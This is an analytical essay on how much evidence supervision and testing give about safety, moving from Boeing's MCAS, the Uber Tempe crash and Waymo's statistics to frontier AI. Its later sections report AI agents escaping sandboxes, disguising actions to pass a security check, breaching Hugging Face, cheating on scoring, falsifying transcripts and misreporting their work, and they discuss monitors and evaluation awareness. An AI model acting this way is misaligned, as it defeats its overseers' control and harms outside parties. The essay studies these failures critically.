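The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The captain's control column shook from take-off, which normally warns that the aircraft is about to stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Then the nose repeatedly dropped. Pilots train for a runaway stabiliser, but in that drill the stabiliser usually keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain corrected it and then started again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer,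 who corrected it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The Ethiopian crew knew more than the first crew, because Boeing and the FAA had told airlines after the first crash to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

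Some commentators blamed the crews, and there is some evidence for this. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the previous evening, and that evening's crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots left the engines near take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. But a design that needs an unusually good crew or an extra pilot is not generally safe. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault in service, two crashed. If crews failed only 1 time in 100, the chance of at least two of the three failing would be about 1 in 3,400.

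The result is less surprising because the failures shared a cause. Boeing had treated the sensor and the pilots as separate lines of defence whose failure rates could be multiplied. But the broken sensor also made the control column shake and triggered conflicting warnings, which made the pilots more likely to fail when they were needed.

The FAA made a similar assumption after the first crash. An internal assessment from December 2018 estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. If the assumed figure was right, the expected number of crashes in the few months before the fix was small, which made the decision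 easier to defend. But nobody had tested the figure on ordinary crews facing the full set of warnings, and the second crash came three months after the assessment.

The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess every case on the MAX in which it had relied on pilots to act immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that might accompany the fault. It wanted the FAA to require the same for other airliners and to develop better ways to check how pilots actually respond. Such checks would be valuable, but showing that failures are rare requires many crews. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test 300 unwarned crews without a failure to show that no more than 1 in 100 fails, and 30,000 to show that no more than 1 in 10,000 does.

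Boeing had a commercial reason not to look too closely. Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required that training. This incentive reveals a weakness in Downer's otherwise persuasive account. Design stability makes an old record good evidence about a new aircraft, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to describe a change as smaller than it is. Downer acknowledges that even modest changes can be fatal. A regulator that relies on similarity therefore has to examine the differences especially carefully, which the FAA did not do with MCAS.

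The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can overcome by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also practise in a simulator. One broken sensor no longer forces an unprepared crew to diagnose the problem in seconds, so the aircraft's safety depends much less on how quickly they react.

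## Driverless cars: evidence after the supervisor is removed

Like Boeing, developers of driverless cars have relied on a person to step in when the automation goes wrong. During testing, that person is a trained driver at the wheel. This precaution is sensible but makes the test mileage hard to interpret, because a good test driver prevents the crashes that the developer needs to count. Some companies now run cars with nobody at the wheel, and those miles are much better evidence of how safely the cars drive on their own.

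### Miles with a test driver

Suppose a fleet covers a million miles without a crash, and its test drivers take control 100 times. Without those takeovers there might have been anywhere from zero to 100 crashes, so the cars' own crash rate could be anything from zero to one per 10,000 miles. To narrow this range, developers study each takeover afterwards and estimate what the car would have done, as Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research institute.

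The estimate requires a model of how the car and everyone around it would behave, since a cyclist in danger may swerve or freeze. If the model predicts that 2 of the 100 takeovers prevented a crash, the cars appear to crash once every 500,000 miles. If it has missed eight others, the true figure is once every 100,000 miles. To check the claim, an outsider has to examine the model, which is much harder than counting crashes. A takeover can also cause a crash, as when one of Uber's test drivers steered away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one.

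### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the test driver, whom Uber called the operator.

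| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classes it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclasses it as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclasses it as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
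| 1.5 | Reclasses it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

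Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. No alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

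The company therefore relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that its software could not. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over if a collision was imminent. Instead she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

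Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and had recently received an award for her performance.

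Uber's operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. Even if she had caught every software failure while looking up, she would have reduced the risk by only a factor of three. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times with no earlier pedestrian collision in the company's records, but those trips were evidence about the software and its operators together. Operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training covered such crossings, so the company knew about the hazard before the software could deal with it.

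### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this arrangement 35 years earlier in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining tasks are to check that the machine is working properly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

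People are bad at monitoring automated systems. A 2020 blog post, *Ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to self-driving cars and quotes its conclusion that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

Taking over is also difficult, because the operator needs the skill to control the machine and enough understanding to diagnose the fault, but gets little practice at either while the automation works. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for. Takeovers also tend to come at the hardest moments, when the machine is in a situation that its designers could not handle.

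The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of these limits. The operator had been monitoring the software for only about 19 minutes and had chosen to watch television, so one could reasonably call her inattention misconduct. But the NTSB considered her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

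Better software can therefore make the supervisor less useful. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the operator misses 1 in 100 of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes these mistakes a tenth as often, but the operator, with less to do, now misses 1 in 20. The crash rate falls only by half, to one every 200,000 miles.

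After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber also limited driving to four hours per shift, which is still eight times the half hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit for keeping effective watch when little happens.

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the handover as a hazard in its own right, in plants where a person shares control with AI or supervises it. The unsafe handovers it lists include those where the machine signals for help too late, the person has stopped watching, or the person takes over without understanding the current state of the plant. The first two closely match what happened at Tempe. The paper also cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, in which staff did not properly complete a switch from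 automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

Mascherona and colleagues argue that designers should show that the risk of handover is acceptable before giving machines more control. They list specific failures that an outsider could test for, which is a good starting point. But they do not estimate how often each failure happens, and without those rates nobody can calculate how much protection a supervisor provides.

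### How many miles would be enough

If cars drive themselves with nobody ready to take over, their crashes can simply be counted, and the remaining difficulty is the distance. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

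3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is low enough. To estimate it to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show parity. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that driverless cars have a low enough death rate.

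Critics have disputed some details of the calculation, but their corrections do not make the task much easier. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275-million-mile result does not use the normal distribution, and at 96 deaths an exact calculation gives almost the same range.

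A deeper objection is that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. A researcher in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Littlewood and Strigini took this approach to software. It can reduce the miles required, but only for an outsider who accepts the earlier evidence. The researcher still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing overoptimistic claims, although some of the miles may not be relevant if anything changes while the cars accumulate them.

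### Waymo's record

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with test drivers on board. The project later became the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. It calculates the human rate from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

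| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation that treats Waymo's crashes as independent and the human rate as exactly known. The human rate has little random error because people drive billions of miles in these cities, but the intervals do not account for mistakes in the human data.

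Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In an earlier Waymo paper covering 56.7 million miles, the reductions for the same three groups were 92%, 82% and 82%, so the benefit has persisted as the fleet has grown.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can repeat the calculation. American regulators require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. Peer-reviewed papers, mostly by Waymo staff, describe its methods. However, outsiders cannot independently confirm the mileage.

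### The human baseline

The average driver may be too low a standard for judging driverless cars. Human crash figures include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, and a careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi may want a comparison with someone like themselves. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober and attentive people. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

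The reply is more convincing about old cars than about bad drivers, but the size of the difference also helps answer the objection about bad drivers. To match Waymo, a careful driver would have to be involved in less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Some people may achieve this, but it is a demanding standard.

Underreporting is another uncertainty. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of human crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. This would not change the conclusion, but it would undercut Waymo's September 2026 claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Waymo reasoned that each of 841 prevented crashes would have hurt at least one person. Without the correction, the number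 of prevented crashes would be only about 510, so 841 is an estimate and not a minimum.

Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which lowers their injury count because nobody inside can be hurt. The airbag figures largely avoid this problem, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and those crashes fell by the same 82%. Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets they serve.

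### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but this does not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, since it includes freeways. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes.

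Waymo cites simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but like the evidence from supervised miles, they depend on a model of what would have happened.

The record is also less informative about new places. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, but Denver does, and in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars there without a driver. Waymo's injury crash rate has been fairly steady across the five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. That steadiness is a good reason to expect similar results in another mild,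 well-mapped city.

Some of the figures for individual cities are weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about two on average over that distance, with a 15% chance of none.

Software updates raise a similar problem, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Waymo says that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Combining them relies on a form of design stability, since the old miles are good evidence about a new version only if it resembles earlier ones. Waymo would have to drive a new version about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show from that version's record alone that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. That would take nearly a month at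 the recent pace of roughly 4 million miles a week, and the public would be exposed to the risk during that time. Waymo therefore evaluates each version before release and makes a separate written case that it is safe enough.

A fault in the shared software could also affect thousands of cars at once. The intervals in the table do not account for this risk, because they assume that crashes are independent. The risk of a disastrous update must be estimated from the number of updates, not the number of miles driven. If a company had released 50 updates without a disaster, the rule of three would show only that the chance of disaster is below about 6% per update.

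### Remote staff and supervising drivers

Waymo's cars still get some help from people. In an unusual situation, a car can send a remote worker a request for information about its surroundings. Waymo says that this remote assistance has helped it to expand safely, and that an independent audit found the arrangement consistent with industry practice and the cars autonomous.

Remote staff have a much less demanding job than the operator in Tempe, because they do not have to notice an emergency and take the wheel within seconds. But the safety record is the combined result of the cars and the remote staff. Measuring the staff's contribution would require data on how often cars request remote help, how quickly they get it, and what happens when nobody answers. Since March 2018, Arizona has required developers to state in writing that a car with nobody inside can reach a reasonably safe state,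 such as a complete stop, if its driving system fails. When the NTSB examined the rule, the state had no process for checking these statements.

In July 2026 Waymo still had a specialist test driver on board while it tested its software in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Supervised testing reveals faults before anyone depends on the car, but it cannot show how safe the car will be without a supervisor.

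Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. This supervisor is never removed, and is usually an ordinary driver without a test driver's training. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on such systems contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. A low crash rate for one of these cars, over any number of miles, would show that the car and its driver are safe together, not that the car could safely drive alone.

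## Advanced AI under its developers' supervision

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also start with specialist supervision. They train and test a new model in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that limit what it can reach. Staff and software monitor what it does, and the company releases it in stages, often to some of its own employees before the public. If the model does no serious harm under these conditions, the company has evidence of specialised safe operation.

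A claim of general safety would be much broader. It would have to hold when millions of people use the same model, many of them connect it to email, bank accounts or company networks, and nobody checks most of what it does. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the claim would also have to hold after people retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

### Protections at each stage

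In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained which protections it relies on as a model moves towards release. The table also draws on IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
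| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work and can connect it to the internet, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment and controls in the surrounding software, with monitoring in most settings |

Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. OpenAI wrote that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on restricting what the model can reach. This is far better than a vague assurance, because OpenAI identifies a protection that might fail and explains what it uses instead. But sandboxes and close supervision work best while few people use a model, and OpenAI has to relax them to make the model useful. By the time the public has access, safety depends much more on alignment.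 Justifying release therefore requires strong evidence that the model has become more trustworthy since training.

Monitoring has limits too. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can catch a model's plan to cheat more easily if the model writes it down. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). The article also reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they understood too little of what it was doing.

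### A long-running model inside the company

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, as OpenAI described on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the exercise's rules called for posting them on a public website. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and posted the results on the website. In another case, a security check blocked the model, which then disguised its actions until the check let it through. Each step could look acceptable by itself,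 so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss the plan.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

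OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since. The episode is a reasonable example of specialists finding a fault before it reached the public. But the report is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks the model had completed in those weeks. Without that number, an outsider can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, and even with it, the result would cover only failures that the new monitor could detect.

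### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own.) The two findings are compatible because the account covered employees' use of one model with new safeguards, whereas the attack came from a test with reduced safeguards. But the account's good news did not hold for OpenAI's long-running models in general.

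The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but got past both restrictions. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report released with it on 26 August.

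| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent leaves a note for others during training | |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | Agents probe the research network | An alert leads staff to the test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity knocks out a shared service | Staff rebuild the service and resume testing |
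| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Agents are working on OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who caused it |
| 19 and 20 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts an investigation, which connects the agents to Hugging Face |

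METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

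Part of the cause was a flaw in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that some were impossible as set. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

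OpenAI later found that training had made matters worse. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had then rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Because OpenAI described how these failures arose, outsiders can use its account to examine other companies' models. However, OpenAI named the failures only after the event.

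The number of agents also mattered. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 agent in 10,000 would start a message board of this kind. A test with 300 agents would have a 3% chance of including such an agent, but a run of 20,000 would have an 86% chance. Once one agent had started the board, hundreds of others could find it and join, so they did not fail independently.

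### How OpenAI found out

The specialists had several chances to stop the agents. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The people who handled the outage in early July did not understand what the message board meant, although another team had seen one in May. As with the Davis-Besse warning before Three Mile Island, the people with the information were not the ones who could act on it.

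Supervision did not end the attack either. METR says that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and that nobody on METR's team knows why so many stopped together. OpenAI's alert came a week later and concerned activity on its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had used, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

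OpenAI's main defence is that its public products have more protection than the test did. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

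This is a good reason not to treat the incident as a measure of ordinary ChatGPT use. But a hundredfold reduction is reassuring only if the starting rate is low. If a model misbehaved in 1 in 100 hard tasks without the extra protection, it would still misbehave in 1 in 10,000 with it, and a service handling a million such tasks a day would see about 100 failures daily. The result also implies that much of the safety comes from the surrounding software, which someone who obtained the bare model could leave out.

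OpenAI describes its protections as layers, any one of which can fail without causing harm. As with an airliner's duplicate parts, their combined strength depends on whether they fail independently. If a model escapes its sandbox in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses 1 escape in 100, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 100,000 per run. But a model good enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses 1 in 5 escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes were small, but monitors and investigators rely on those transcripts.

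METR's evidence is incomplete. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, could not cover the earlier incidents in training, and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

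### Incidents at other developers

Other developers have reported similar incidents. Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude got out of its tests and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says that Meta has also reported a model reaching real organisations during an evaluation. This makes it hard to blame a single careless company.

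### The case for limited, monitored use

Developers argue that they can't foresee every fault, so they should let a few people use a model under close supervision, learn from what goes wrong and expand access gradually. OpenAI lists learning from this "iterative deployment" among its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The July account is a fair example, because repeating the existing tests might never have revealed the problem. Those tests were too short for a model that could work for days.

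In September 2026, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Even so, internal testing found faults and the company gave up a product because of them, as should happen when supervision works.

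Detection has also become faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident with new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors, which weakens the replay as evidence.

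A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

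One quick detection can't establish how often the monitor works, because the escapes it misses aren't counted. Staged escapes would be better evidence. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models trying to break out of its sandboxes, so it could publish how many attempts they made and how many the monitor caught. If the monitor caught all of 300 varied attempts, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1 in 100 for attempts of that kind. A stronger model might still find another way out, so OpenAI would have to repeat the exercise for each stronger model.

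Supervision also slows development and requires more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to monitor less after a few months without an incident. OpenAI says it has accepted such delays and extra computing without knowing whether its competitors do the same.

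OpenAI's critics think it accepted too few. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a company that monitors more will find more incidents. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the assessors' access is narrower than OpenAI promised.

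### A new leader every seven weeks

People in aviation also learn from use, but they accumulate service experience on designs that change very little. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the leading AI model across all developers changed about every seven weeks. Each company replaces its own best model less often, and older models stay in use after they lose the lead. Still, these frequent changes mean that the most capable model at any moment usually has a short record of use.

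A million copies of a model running day and night would log a billion hours of use in six weeks, far more than aircraft testers could, but an hour of use counts as evidence only if somebody would notice a failure. Failures of AI models can be harder to notice than an airliner crash. OpenAI's agents left their first note on 12 May, and the company did not understand the full problem until 20 July, almost ten weeks later. Its technical report appeared 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. At that pace, investigators finish explaining one model's failure at about the time another model becomes the most capable.

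Successive AI models are also less alike than successive airliners. The name GPT-6.1 Astra suggested a small update, but the model was less honest than its predecessor. A model's behaviour depends heavily on the final stages of training, so models built from the same base can behave quite differently. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's network in July came from the same family as Astra, and in its defence OpenAI stresses in the technical report that the two models' later training differed. That may be a good reason not to hold the incident against Astra, but by the same reasoning, one model's good record is poor evidence about the next model in the family.

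Developers could respond by changing less between versions, or by leaving each version in limited use for longer. Either would slow them down in a competitive market. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it described as unrelated to any safety incident. A delay before training gives staff time to prepare, but a model can't build up a service record until it has been trained and put into use.

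### Why test results may not carry over

Even a model that never changed could behave differently in use than in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings where researchers obtained them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, NPR also quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University. She says that each step from a bare model to a model with tools, and then to several models working together, adds new sources of variation.

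The incidents of 2026 illustrate several of these differences. OpenAI's tests for the long-running model were shorter than the work it later did. ExploitGym scored each agent separately, but the agents acted as a group. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software reliable in one environment may fail in another. Their warning applies more strongly here because tests use a fixed list of situations while users keep inventing new ones, and because the model's own actions can change its environment.

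An AI model can recognise when it is being tested and may then behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness that bridges and valves don't have. The Boeing test pilots who knew that a fault was coming had a similar advantage over ordinary crews. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe that nobody is watching.

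Suppose evaluators run 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would normally put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only 300 show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If nobody knows what share it recognised, the 3,000 successes set no useful limit, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

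Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The ExploitGym agents wrote at length about how the scoring might work and still attacked a real company, though some noted that the attack was probably outside their task. A model might also do something in an exercise that it would not do for a customer, so the test would exaggerate the danger. Evaluators therefore can't correct every result in the same direction.

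OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop if the figure passes a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also advise against letting automated graders see a model's written reasoning during training, because this could teach the model to hide its plans. Both measures are sensible, but they assume that a model that suspects it is being tested will usually say so in its reasoning.

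Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task itself. This is reassuring because people can correct a model that cheats for a better score more easily than one that is waiting for supervision to end. The July agents fit this pattern, since they went to extraordinary lengths to pass a test and METR found no larger purpose behind the attack. But they still breached Hugging Face.

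### Open-weight models

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face incident. If the four-month lag applied to those capabilities, open-weight models would match July's public models by about November.

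That estimate is rough. It is an average, so the lag may be longer for some skills than for others. The comparison with models already on sale may also be too pessimistic, because a private research model caused most of the trouble in July. An open-weight model could match the skill without the same tendency to misuse it, although a criminal would only need the model to follow instructions.

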